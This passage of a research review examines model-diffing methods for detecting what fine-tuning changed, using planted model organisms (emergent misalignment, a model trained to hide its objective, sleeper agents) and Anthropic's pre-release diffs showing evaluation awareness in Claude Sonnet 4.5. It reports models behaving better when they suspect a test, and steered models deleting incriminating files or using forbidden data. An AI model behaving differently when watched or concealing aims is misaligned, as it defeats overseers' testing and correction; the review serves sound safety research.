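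If emergent misalignment were a single role, the model should describe itself consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this on six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each trained on a different kind of harmful data. They asked each version whether it resembled a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned AI 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always picked the aligned one, although the legal and security versions were just as harmful. The insecure-code version also recognised its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time when each was shown next to an alternative. So training on harmful data doesn't always produce a character that sees itself as misaligned,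 though a misaligned character might also lie about this.

Costa and Vicente propose a third reading, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. When they asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness, but most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. Switching to a toxic character the model could already play would not produce that pattern. In Qwen3, the activations for 1,000 characters also varied along fewer independent directions after insecure training. At the final layer, the effective number of directions was 10.5% below the original, about 7 percentage points more than the change after secure training. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the insecure and secure models was only about half a point, and there was one training run of each kind. Costa and Vicente accept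 that such damage could occur together with a shift towards a darker character.

If the assistant adopts a harmful character by default, that counts as a value change for practical purposes. Whether the character is a role or reflects the model's own aims matters mainly when the developer tries to remove the behaviour. If training has only replaced one role with another, the old one may return in situations that the new training did not cover. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard alignment training made a misaligned model behave safely in chats but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. The model could have dropped a role only in chat, or it could have had an aim that chat training did not change.

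## Models with a known, planted change

Nobody has a complete list of what training changed in a real update, so nobody can say what a diff missed. Researchers therefore also test diffing methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait, such as the sleeper agents in Bricken and colleagues' experiments. If a method finds the trait without access to the training data, it might also find a similar change in a model whose training is less well understood.

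A reviewer looking for value changes also needs to know whether the method can distinguish a planted fact from a planted aim. A model trained on false reports about a drug and a model trained to promote the drug would both behave differently when the drug comes up. A test scored only on whether someone identified the drug as the subject of the change would treat the two models as the same.

### Four recipes for a planted change

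Most of the model organisms in recent tests come from four recipes. To plant a false fact, researchers have a language model write about 40,000 documents that treat the claim as true, then train the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. One set of documents gives wrong baking advice, such as baking cakes at 450°F. Another reports that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban that they actually rejected.

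The second recipe causes emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous extreme-sports advice. The third trains a model to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The fourth, called subliminal learning, trains a model only on number sequences generated by another model with a preference for cats, and the trained model develops the same preference.

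### Three ways to read the difference

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each organism and its original on 10,000 random web texts. At the middle layer, they subtracted one model's activation from the other's at each of the first five tokens, then averaged over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j} \right) .$$

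The averages reflected the planted change even though the texts were unrelated to it. The researchers used Patchscope to turn each average into words. It gives the model a prompt that gets it to repeat a word, replaces the last activation with the averaged difference, and records which words the model then predicts. They also steered the fine-tuned model with each average while it answered 20 ordinary requests. When the request was for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response from the model with a planted love of cats included a cosy cat coffee. They call this set of tools the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

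Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, used only the models' outputs. Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, $\ell^v(x)$, which depends on the text $x$ so far. For each piece of text, they computed

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

and kept the 100 tokens that had risen most. They then ranked tokens by how often they made this list. With 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, a token that makes the list 6,000 times has a frequency of 20%. A token can rank highly even if the model would almost never say it, which helps with a trait that rarely shows in conversation.

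The third method, from *Delta-Crosscoder*, addresses the tendency of crosscoders to fill their dictionaries with shared features. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and adds a term to the loss that only these features can reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \left( h^B - h^A \right) - \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{reserved}} f_i \left( d_i^B - d_i^A \right) \Big\rVert^2 ,$$

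where A is the original model and B the fine-tuned one. Part of the training text consists of 200,000 prompts, half of them answered by each model. Both models then process all the answers, so the data contain many passages where fine-tuning made a difference. For each organism, the researchers examined only the three reserved features with the most lopsided norms.

### What earns a good score

The test of ADL's usefulness was whether an agent based on GPT-5 could use its output to work out what the model had been trained on. The agent could also ask both models a limited number of questions. A second language model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric for each recipe. The comparison agent had no activation differences but could ask more questions. The table gives results for 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

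| Agent | Questions allowed | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, and it persisted when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5. But to earn a grade of 2 for a false fact, the agent only had to name the general topic, such as cake baking. For harmful advice, it only had to identify the field, such as medicine, or say that the advice was bad. An agent that reported "trained on medical text" would therefore count towards the 91% without saying anything about the model's aims. Without asking questions, the agent reliably detected bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six harmful-advice organisms.

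*Delta-Crosscoder* reports finding a feature with the expected effect in all ten of its organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared features found one in six. A BatchTopK crosscoder found one in four with 400 active features, and in four or five with 200 (the paper gives both figures). The researchers judged success by steering with each feature and reading the texts that activated it, and they knew what they were looking for. In a separate test, a GPT-5.2 grader was given only steered answers and activating texts, with no hint of the subject. On ADL's rubric, the features scored about as well as ADL for false facts and harmful advice, equally well for the secret word, and worse for the love of cats.

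The researchers also checked for false alarms by applying the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the relative norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations, which leaves the new loss term with nothing to fit. Two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different random seeds would make a harder test.

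Diff Mining's hardest test was a version of Llama 3.3 70B built for an auditing game, in which teams try to uncover a model's hidden objective. Its developers taught it 52 false claims about reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it to conceal what it had learned. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Human teams had spent tens of hours on such models and had not always succeeded. A single run of Diff Mining on ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic".

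Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to claims while looking at the list of 52 claims, and some of the matches are loose. For example, they linked "math" to a claim that reward models favor answers that reassure users that maths can be difficult. An auditor without the list would see "math" among stray digits and prepositions and could not guess the claim. Even "chocolate" is ambiguous. The model might believe that graders like chocolate, like chocolate itself, or add chocolate to recipes to earn a higher score, and only the last two would be aims.

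### Facts and aims through the same procedure

The table sorts the changes by kind, including two that researchers did not plant for these tests. One is in a Llama model that another developer had trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning. The other is a by-product of the false-fact documents, which had headings in capitals.

| Change | Kind | Methods that found it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
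| False claims about cakes, a Kansas vote and other subjects | Knowledge | ADL, Delta-Crosscoder, Diff Mining | Words and texts about the subject |
| Reasoning learned from DeepSeek R1 | Skill, with a style | Diff Mining | "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" |
| Headings in capitals | Style | Diff Mining | Pieces of capitalised words |
| Hinting at a secret word | Skill, with a rule about what to withhold | ADL, Delta-Crosscoder, Diff Mining | The game, or words related to the secret |
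| Love of cats | Value, narrow | ADL, Delta-Crosscoder (weak steering), Diff Mining | Words for cats |
| Love of mathematics | Value, narrow | Diff Mining | Mathematical words in many languages |
| Harmful advice | Value, for practical purposes | ADL, Delta-Crosscoder | The field of the advice, and sometimes the harm |

The methods succeed in every row, so a reviewer cannot tell from a success which kind of change they have found. The clearest example is the maths-loving model, which its developers trained to love mathematics and find beauty in it. Diff Mining's list for this model consists largely of words such as "mathematics", "calculus" and "algebra". The method might well produce the same list for a model that had only read a lot of mathematics or become better at it.

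Steering has the same limitation when it is used to test whether a feature can create the planted behaviour. The original Llama correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when the cake feature was added. Adding the misalignment feature to an original model likewise made it give harmful answers. Both features pass the test, though one encodes a belief about ovens and the other something closer to an aim.

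A label could even suggest the wrong kind of change. The strongest feature in the Kansas organism activates on words such as "abortion", "majority" and "vote", and adding it makes the model mention public approval of the abortion ban when answering unrelated questions. A reviewer might reasonably record this as a new political preference, but the researchers had planted a false election result.

Some of the evidence these methods produce does help to tell the difference. In the organisms trained on bad medical advice, adding the misalignment feature often led to harmful suggestions, such as risky financial ones, with no explicit medical guidance. A feature for the topic of medicine would not do that, so this one meets the criterion of breadth better than the cake feature does. ADL's steered answers also show a stance that its word lists lack. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice,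 the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments", which a cautious adviser would be just as likely to use. The steered model, however, urged users to triple their risk. The agent correctly inferred a bias towards risky strategies from this and earned the top grade.

Text that resembles the training data shows what the data contained, but not whether the model adopted the attitude expressed in it. None of the 33 organisms was a matched model trained on sound financial advice, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would wrongly report a bias towards risk.

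The love of cats is the purest example of a planted preference, since the model presumably knows no more about cats than before. Delta-Crosscoder's feature for it had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for its favourite animal, subtracting the feature made it answer that it had none. Adding the feature to the original model made it express affection for cats, dogs and elephants. The feature is most active on cat words and on number patterns like those in the training data, so it seems to combine the preference with the format in which the model learned it. A reviewer would learn more from asking the model for its favourite animal than from the list of words that activate the feature, because the question is at least about preference.

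### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

In all these organisms, the last round of training mainly taught the planted change. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspected that this makes the organisms unrealistically easy to diagnose. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always representing "this is about cakes", even at the start of an unrelated web page. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects, so the model can't use this shortcut.

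They tested this explanation by removing the constant part of the change. At every token, they set the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ back to its value in the original model and left everything else alone:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{after}} + \frac{\bar\delta \cdot \left( h^{\text{before}} - h^{\text{after}} \right)}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}\, \bar\delta .$$

In three small models, this made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also made predictions of ordinary web text better, as one would expect if the constant signal were a form of overfitting. In the Gemma model, it made predictions of web text slightly worse, but control directions had a similar effect.

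The signal is strong enough to hide other changes. When the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model, so that the difference also included all of chat training, the agent was about as good at identifying false facts as before. Chat training on its own left little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a broader domain left weaker traces that the method could partly read.

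The researchers then diluted the training data by mixing ordinary web text into the 40,000 false-fact documents, from a tenth as many samples to twice as many. To check whether the false belief had survived, they averaged results from multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a comparison in which the model judged which of two accounts was more likely to be true. Even the smallest addition made the traces much weaker. When the two amounts were equal, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the traces to the level of an unrelated model, but the false belief weakened too. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the belief weakened considerably less. A model can therefore keep most of a planted belief even when the method no longer finds it easily.

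Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution with a Qwen model and the cake documents. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, and an agent given its list also scored higher. The result is encouraging but rests on a single family of false facts. The comparison also used a version of ADL that reads the differences directly through the output matrix. That version worked less well than Patchscope in Minder, Slocum and colleagues' study.

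As Kocher and colleagues diluted the training data with more web text, tokens related to pornography also often rose, which a reviewer could misread. They suggest that the web text contains such language, or that chat training had suppressed these tokens and further training on ordinary text brought them back. If the model also became more willing to write such material, that might be a value change, but a reviewer cannot tell from a list of tokens whether it did.

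These results make success on undiluted organisms a weaker reason to rely on a method. In a real update, a value change would probably come from varied conversations within a much larger training mixture, and would compete with everything else the model learned.

### Models that describe their own changes

Using fine-tuned models that other people made for their own purposes also makes the test more realistic. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 such models from Hugging Face, all built on Qwen3-14B or Gemma 3 12B. Many had nothing to do with safety, but fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals as a side effect. The researchers wanted the models to report such side effects themselves.

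They first measured the effects. Each model and its original answered 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and a language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. For category $c$, the shift is

$$\Delta e_c = e_c(\text{fine-tuned}) - e_c(\text{original}) ,$$

where $e_c$ is the average score. A positive shift means that the model became riskier. They then trained an introspection adapter, a small add-on that works with any of the fine-tuned versions of one original model, to answer questions such as how its safety level on weapons had shifted. A standard adapter processes the same input as the layer it is attached to. The new version, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter, receives the original layer's output and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs.

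The table shows how often each method correctly chose between "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier". The probe uses the models' activations, and the baseline always gives the most common label in the training set. "New" fine-tunes and categories did not appear in training.

| Test | Original model | Most common label | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tunes, familiar categories | Qwen3 | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
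| | Gemma 3 | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Familiar fine-tunes, new categories | Qwen3 | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| | Gemma 3 | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| New fine-tunes, new categories | Qwen3 | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| | Gemma 3 | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The last two rows best match the situation of a reviewer looking for an unexpected problem in a new model. In those rows, the delta-aware adapter beats the baseline by 8 points for Qwen and by less than 1 for Gemma. The Gemma adapter's macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, was 26.3, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing, so the adapter must have relied heavily on the common label. Yoshida and colleagues accept that classification alone doesn't establish a practical advantage over the probe.

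The adapters can also write a report of what changed, which the probe cannot. A language model judged each report against ten reference reports written by a model that had compared the two versions' answers. The same models' reports scored far better with an adapter than without one, and the delta-aware adapter did best throughout.

Some evidence suggests that the answers draw on the actual change. The researchers took pairs of fine-tuned models, one safer and one riskier than the original, and replaced parts of one model's fine-tuning contribution with the other's. This moved the answer towards the other model's answer more in the delta-aware version than in the standard one. They had selected ten pairs that already answered correctly under all 50 wordings of the question, so the result describes the adapter at its best.

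The target here is a change in behaviour, which is closer to values than a training topic is. But harmful compliance, like refusal, depends on the model's skill and its beliefs about the situation as well as its values. Compliance can also fall because fine-tuning damaged the model, and an incoherent answer about malware would probably get the label "safer". The reference reports describe differences between answers, so even a perfect self-report of this kind would not show what caused those differences.

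### What a proper benchmark would contain

A benchmark for sorting changes by type would need models that have changed in different ways on the same topic. Suppose drug B works better than drug A, and researchers train five copies of a model on equal amounts of text about drug A. The first copy comes to believe, from false reports, that A works better. The second learns to promote A while believing that B is better. The third gets better at calculating doses of A, the fourth writes longer and warmer answers about A, and the fifth comes to believe that its users cannot tolerate B. A list of topic words would be much the same for all five copies, but their answers to three questions would differ.

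| What training plants | Which drug works better in general? | Which should this patient take? | And if the patient tolerates B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | A | A | A |
| Aim of promoting A | B | A | A |
| Skill with doses | B | B | B |
| Style | B | B | B |
| Situation belief | B | A | B |

Accuracy on dose calculations would separate the skill from the style. The researchers would use these questions to confirm that training had produced each change, as Minder, Slocum and colleagues did for false beliefs. They would then give a diffing method the original and one of the copies and ask which kind of change it was. Random guessing would be right a fifth of the time, and naming the drug would get no credit. Each copy should be made at several dilutions and from several random seeds. Some copies should be trained only on ordinary text to measure false alarms.

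An agent with only chat access could solve this benchmark if it asked about the two drugs. The benchmark should therefore include such an agent as a baseline. It should also include models trained to conceal the change, as in the auditing game. Diffing may be most useful for suggesting what to ask about. ADL's agent already worked this way, and asking five questions raised its success rate from 82% to 91%.

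Some existing model pairs come close to isolating a change in values. Vetter and colleagues' harmful and benign models give advice in the same field and differ in its quality, but a model trained on wrong medical advice may also have learned wrong medical facts. A third model, trained on documents that state the same false facts without giving advice, would help separate the change in values from the change in knowledge. Li and colleagues' models, which ended up with different values after identical alignment fine-tuning, are a closer match for a change in aims.

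## Diffs made before commercial models were released

A developer that diffs its own model before release has no list of planted changes to check the result against. The best-documented case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Anthropic published the diff in the model's *System Card* (2025), the report on capabilities and safety tests that accompanies a release. This was the first system card for which Anthropic used tools from interpretability research to evaluate a model.

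### One dictionary, eight sets of prompts

Anthropic trained one sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a checkpoint from partway through post-training. It found that the autoencoder reconstructed other checkpoints about as well, with about as many active features. It then applied the autoencoder to an early post-training checkpoint and to the final model, averaged each feature's activity over all tokens, and ranked the features by how much that average changed between the two.

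OpenAI used essentially the same method to find its "toxic persona" feature. Anything the model had already learned by the early checkpoint cancels out in the diff, and the dictionary may miss concepts that appeared only late in training.

Anthropic repeated the ranking on eight sets of prompts. Four came from its alignment tests and gave the model a chance to misbehave: synthetic honeypots, a blackmail suite, research sabotage and financial crimes. The other four were questions about the model's opinions, a sycophancy test, ordinary pre-training documents and generic chat questions. The last two served mainly as controls.

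For the synthetic honeypots, Anthropic measured feature activity only on the prompts, while for the other alignment tests it also included the model's responses. When responses are included, a feature for fakery can become more active just because the final model more often writes that a scenario looks like a test. On the honeypot prompts, both checkpoints were given the same text, so a rise in activity means that training changed how the model processes it.

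### What the top-ten lists contained

For six of the prompt sets, Anthropic published the ten features that rose most in each. The table sorts these 60 entries by their labels. A few could go in a neighbouring column without changing the overall pattern.

| Prompt set | Layout, code, chat markers, word fragments | Subject, genre or tone | Fakery, fiction or AI safety | Harmful requests or refusal | Manner of answering |
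|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Blackmail | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Research sabotage | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Financial crimes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Generic chat | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 2 |

Nearly half the entries concern layout, code or chat markers. On the financial crimes prompts, "Fake or suspicious content" ranks third and "Colons after JSON field names in schemas" ranks fourth. On generic chat questions, nine of the ten features mark where a turn begins, who is speaking or how a question opens. The tenth responds to fragments of mathematical and technical terms.

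None of the 60 labels describes a choice between outcomes. "Helpful, accommodating assistant responses" comes fairly close, and it ranks second on the sycophancy prompts. The model became less sycophantic in Anthropic's behavioural tests, though a reviewer might conclude from this label that it had become more eager to please. Anthropic pointed to several features for factual explanation on the same list and suggested that the model may have learned to explain facts where it used to agree.

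The feature that rose most on the financial crimes prompts is labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". The label is weak evidence of a new interest in sex, because the feature may respond to role-play in general. If it does, its increase would be one more sign that the model took the scenario for fiction.

People overwrote the automatic labels of five features, which account for 13 of the 60 entries. One is the role-play feature, and the other four make up the whole fakery column: "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". Anthropic's main finding therefore depends entirely on labels that people rewrote, and the published lists don't include the originals. Automatic labels can be unreliable, so the rewriting isn't a reason to distrust the new ones. Anthropic also published some of the evidence for them. For example, the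 machine-generated text feature promotes the word "lorem", from the standard Latin filler text.

The label "Fake or suspicious content" is ambiguous. The feature is active on false statements and invented terms, and it promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". In a scenario about falsified accounts, it could be active because the scenario is invented or because somebody in it is committing fraud.

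The prompts largely determined what the diff showed. On pre-training documents, hardly any features changed. A reviewer using only those documents and generic chat would have concluded that post-training mainly taught the model to recognise the chat format. The features for fakery appeared because Anthropic already had prompts about blackmail and sabotage. Anthropic needed a good guess about which situations would show a change, though it didn't have to guess which features would change. By then, it had also noticed that the model was saying more often that it was being tested.

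Two features that became less active on the honeypot evaluations look more like evidence of a value change. One is active on text from mystical and often harmful AI personas, and the other on jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic interpreted their decline as a sign that training had genuinely improved alignment by suppressing alternative, misaligned personas. That would fit OpenAI's findings on persona features in GPT-4o. But if the model no longer associates a scenario with stories about evil AIs, its interpretation of the scenario may also have changed, and Anthropic's steering experiments did not include either feature.

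### Suppressing the signs of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To find out whether this recognition affected Sonnet 4.5's behavior, Anthropic steered the final model away from 14 directions. Four were the features for fakery, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety. Six were related features found in other ways, such as one for living in a simulation or dream. The remaining four came from pairs of prompts, one describing the situation as real and the other as a test.

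The table gives the results for three of the alignment tests. The "Misaligned, steered" column gives the highest rate for any of the directions.

| Test | Said it was a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
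| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. For most directions, this steering produced misaligned actions in 0% to 5% of cases. Anthropic also steered away from ten random features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions, so the increase in misaligned actions was not just an effect of disturbing the model.

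In longer simulated conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing some of the directions also increased misconduct. When the model misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing harmful aims of its own. None of the interventions made it behave worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

Anthropic then looked for the same connection without steering. It took an earlier checkpoint that still misbehaved sometimes and collected ten of its responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to play some part in the model's ordinary behavior, but they explain little of the variation between responses.

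### How a situation belief can pass for a value

A feature for recognising tests represents a model's belief about its situation, and two models with the same preferences can differ in that belief. Because the belief affects behaviour, a change in it can look like a change in values.

The size of the illusion is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the share of scenarios that a model takes to be tests, $m_{\text{test}}$ its rate of misconduct in those, and $m_{\text{real}}$ its rate in the scenarios it takes to be real. A tester who doesn't know which is which observes

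$$m = q\, m_{\text{test}} + (1 - q)\, m_{\text{real}} .$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it believes are real. At an early checkpoint it suspects a test 20% of the time, so the observed rate of misbehavior is 8%. By the end of training it suspects a test 90% of the time, and the observed rate is 1%. Misbehavior appears to have fallen by seven eighths, although the model would still misbehave just as often in scenarios it believes are real.

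The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement could be due to evaluation awareness. On the synthetic honeypots, misconduct fell from about 11% in Sonnet 4 to zero, and the most effective steering raised it again by 8 or 9 points. On research sabotage, it fell by over 40 points, and steering raised it by only a few. Evaluation awareness might therefore explain most of the improvement on the honeypots but very little on research sabotage. These estimates are rough because steering may not have completely removed Sonnet 4.5's belief that it was being tested, Sonnet 4 may have held that belief too, and choosing the most effective of 14 directions makes the effect look larger.

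The 8 to 9% figure comes from one set of contrived scenarios, very similar to some that Anthropic had used in training, and the model was under an artificial influence during the test. It therefore isn't a reliable estimate of Sonnet 4.5's true rate of misconduct. Anthropic expects evaluation awareness to matter less in more realistic tests.

It is also odd that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it suspected a test, because a model that cared only about consequences would have less reason to refuse in an invented scenario, where nobody gets hurt. Anthropic found no evidence that the model wanted to fool its examiners, which would explain the behaviour, and no features for deception or secrecy appeared in its diffs. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test brings the model's ethical principles to mind. If so, the principles are real but the model applies them less reliably when nothing prompts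 it to, and a reviewer would want to record that as a fact about its values.

### Objections to the experiment

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, praised Anthropic's graph of the steering results and described moving away from unsteered Sonnet 4.5 on the graph as moving towards Sonnet 4. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* stressed that the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier ones and that nothing suggested it was secretly misaligned.

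Steering might also have changed something other than the model's belief about being tested. Anthropic considered whether its directions mixed evaluation awareness with ethical conduct, and thought it unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad behaviour. This argument is weaker for "Fake or suspicious content", since that feature also promotes "fraud". If suppressing it made the model worse at noticing wrongdoing, misconduct would rise even if the belief stayed the same. In one audit, however, the steered model used forbidden data while stating that this broke the rules, so it still recognised the wrongdoing in that case.

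Another possible explanation is that steering damaged the model. Anthropic adjusted the steering strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled transcripts, but a model can reason badly and still write clearly. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision. Unsteered models usually argue themselves into such actions, and Anthropic accepted that the intervention might have impaired this model's reasoning. The random features make general damage less likely, but they also had less effect on how often the model mentioned a test, so they may have disturbed it less.

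Finally, a model that stops mentioning tests may still believe that it is in one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) supports this objection with a later experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers applied an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, to 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail test. They counted a response as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common. Because one mention in 50 descriptions was enough, the count probably includes some false positives, but it is still a reason to think that steering only partly changed the belief.

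### Amplifying the difference between two models

The Sonnet 4.5 card also used logit diff amplification, a technique that Aranguri and McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire proposed in 2025. It needs only the models' outputs, and exaggerates the difference between their logits at each step:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha \left( \ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}} \right) .$$

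The text comes from the old model when $\alpha = -1$, from the new model when $\alpha = 0$, and from a hypothetical model with double the change when $\alpha = 1$. Diff Mining uses the same difference to list tokens, whereas amplification produces whole responses that people can read.

Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, the formula multiplies each token's probability by a power of its growth:

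$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{new}} \left( \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} \right)^{\alpha} .$$

Suppose a rebuke opens 0.1% of the old model's responses and 1% of the new model's. Its probability has grown tenfold, so with $\alpha = 1$ its weight is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. All other openings have a combined weight of 0.99 × (0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.98, so the amplified model opens with a rebuke with probability 0.1/1.08, or about 9%. A tester would need around 100 responses to see one rebuke from the new model, but only about 11 from the amplified one.

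Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier checkpoint and with Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, amplification made the model say more often, and earlier in its response, that the scenario was a test. Sometimes the amplified model recognised a test where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. This suggests the ordinary model's outputs already leaned slightly towards calling the scenario a test.

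On the other prompts, the most notable effect was that the model became blunter. When a user stated something false, the amplified version sometimes opened by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably resulted from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, and warns that taking these too far could make a model rude.

The new model's bluntness is a change in style, but the fall in sycophancy that came with it may be a change in values. The two are easy to confuse because a blunt answer sounds honest. Amplification can't separate them, since it exaggerates all the changes together. A tester could ask the old and new models to correct the same false statement gently. If the new model still corrects it more often, something besides its tone has changed.

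The amplified model's behaviour is also an extrapolation. A rare response that becomes common under amplification is a clue about the direction of training, but its frequency in the amplified model doesn't show how often users will see it.

### Hand-picked features in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic also diffed its next large models but published less of what it found. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it inspected the ten features that had changed most on each of several tests and published a selection with their ranks. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it published a few of the features it called more notable and interpretable, without ranks. The table gives examples from both models, and its last column applies the four-way sorting, which Anthropic did not use.

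| Model and test | Feature | Change | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, requests to deceive users | Prompt injection override commands | rose (2nd) | situation belief: the request is an attack |
| Opus 4.5, sycophancy | AI assistant hedging response | rose (2nd) | style, or more candour about doubt |
| Opus 4.5, blackmail | Narrative storytelling prose | rose (2nd) | situation belief: the scenario is a story |
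| Opus 4.5, blackmail | Refusal of harmful or manipulative instructions | fell (5th) | value, or situation belief |
| Opus 4.6, agentic misalignment | AIs in science fiction | fell | situation belief: the scenario is less like a film |
| Opus 4.6, honesty | Uncertainty and factual accuracy | rose | value, or skill at judging what it knows |
| Opus 4.6, sycophancy | Scepticism about supernatural claims | rose | knowledge, or readiness to disagree |
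| Opus 4.6, many tests | Spiritual and metaphysical content | rose | unclear |

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a text to hijack the model that reads it. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.5 may have learned to refuse requests to deceive users by treating those requests like prompt injections. If so, the model might be less reluctant to deceive when a request looks legitimate, and a test that counted only refusals would not detect this.

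A refusal feature declined on the blackmail test. Several features for harmful content also declined on the agentic tests, while one for storytelling rose. Anthropic says the significance of these trends is unclear, but that the model may have come to see the scenarios as low-stakes fiction. The changes in these ten features could therefore reflect either weaker scruples or changed beliefs, and the ranking can't show which.

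Opus 4.5 also had a feature whose label would sound like a value. The feature promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful", and it rose substantially early in post-training. It was active on the markers around tool calls and reasoning, on seemingly random pieces of images, and on part of the sentence in which Claude introduces itself as Anthropic's assistant, so its function is unclear. A reviewer who saw only the promoted words might report that the model was becoming loyal to someone. Another feature, for blunt speech, rose during training, and Anthropic again suspected that this was a by-product of training against sycophancy.

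Anthropic reported no particularly concerning patterns for Opus 4.6, in contrast to the dramatic rise in evaluation awareness it had found in Sonnet 4.5. Many of the changes it listed matched what it had trained for, such as more attention to accuracy in honesty tests, which is mildly reassuring. But people chose the examples for being notable and interpretable, so readers cannot tell what share of the top features concerned formatting or had no clear meaning. They could have left out a worrying feature with a dull or confusing label, as Claude did when it sorted the features of a sleeper agent.

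The feature for spiritual content rose on a wide range of tests, but such a rise is weak evidence about behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits, Opus 4.6 showed less spiritual behaviour than Opus 4.5. The results are compatible, because the diff compares checkpoints of Opus 4.6 and the audits compare two finished models. But a prediction based on the diff that Opus 4.6 would have more mystical conversations than Opus 4.5 would have been wrong.

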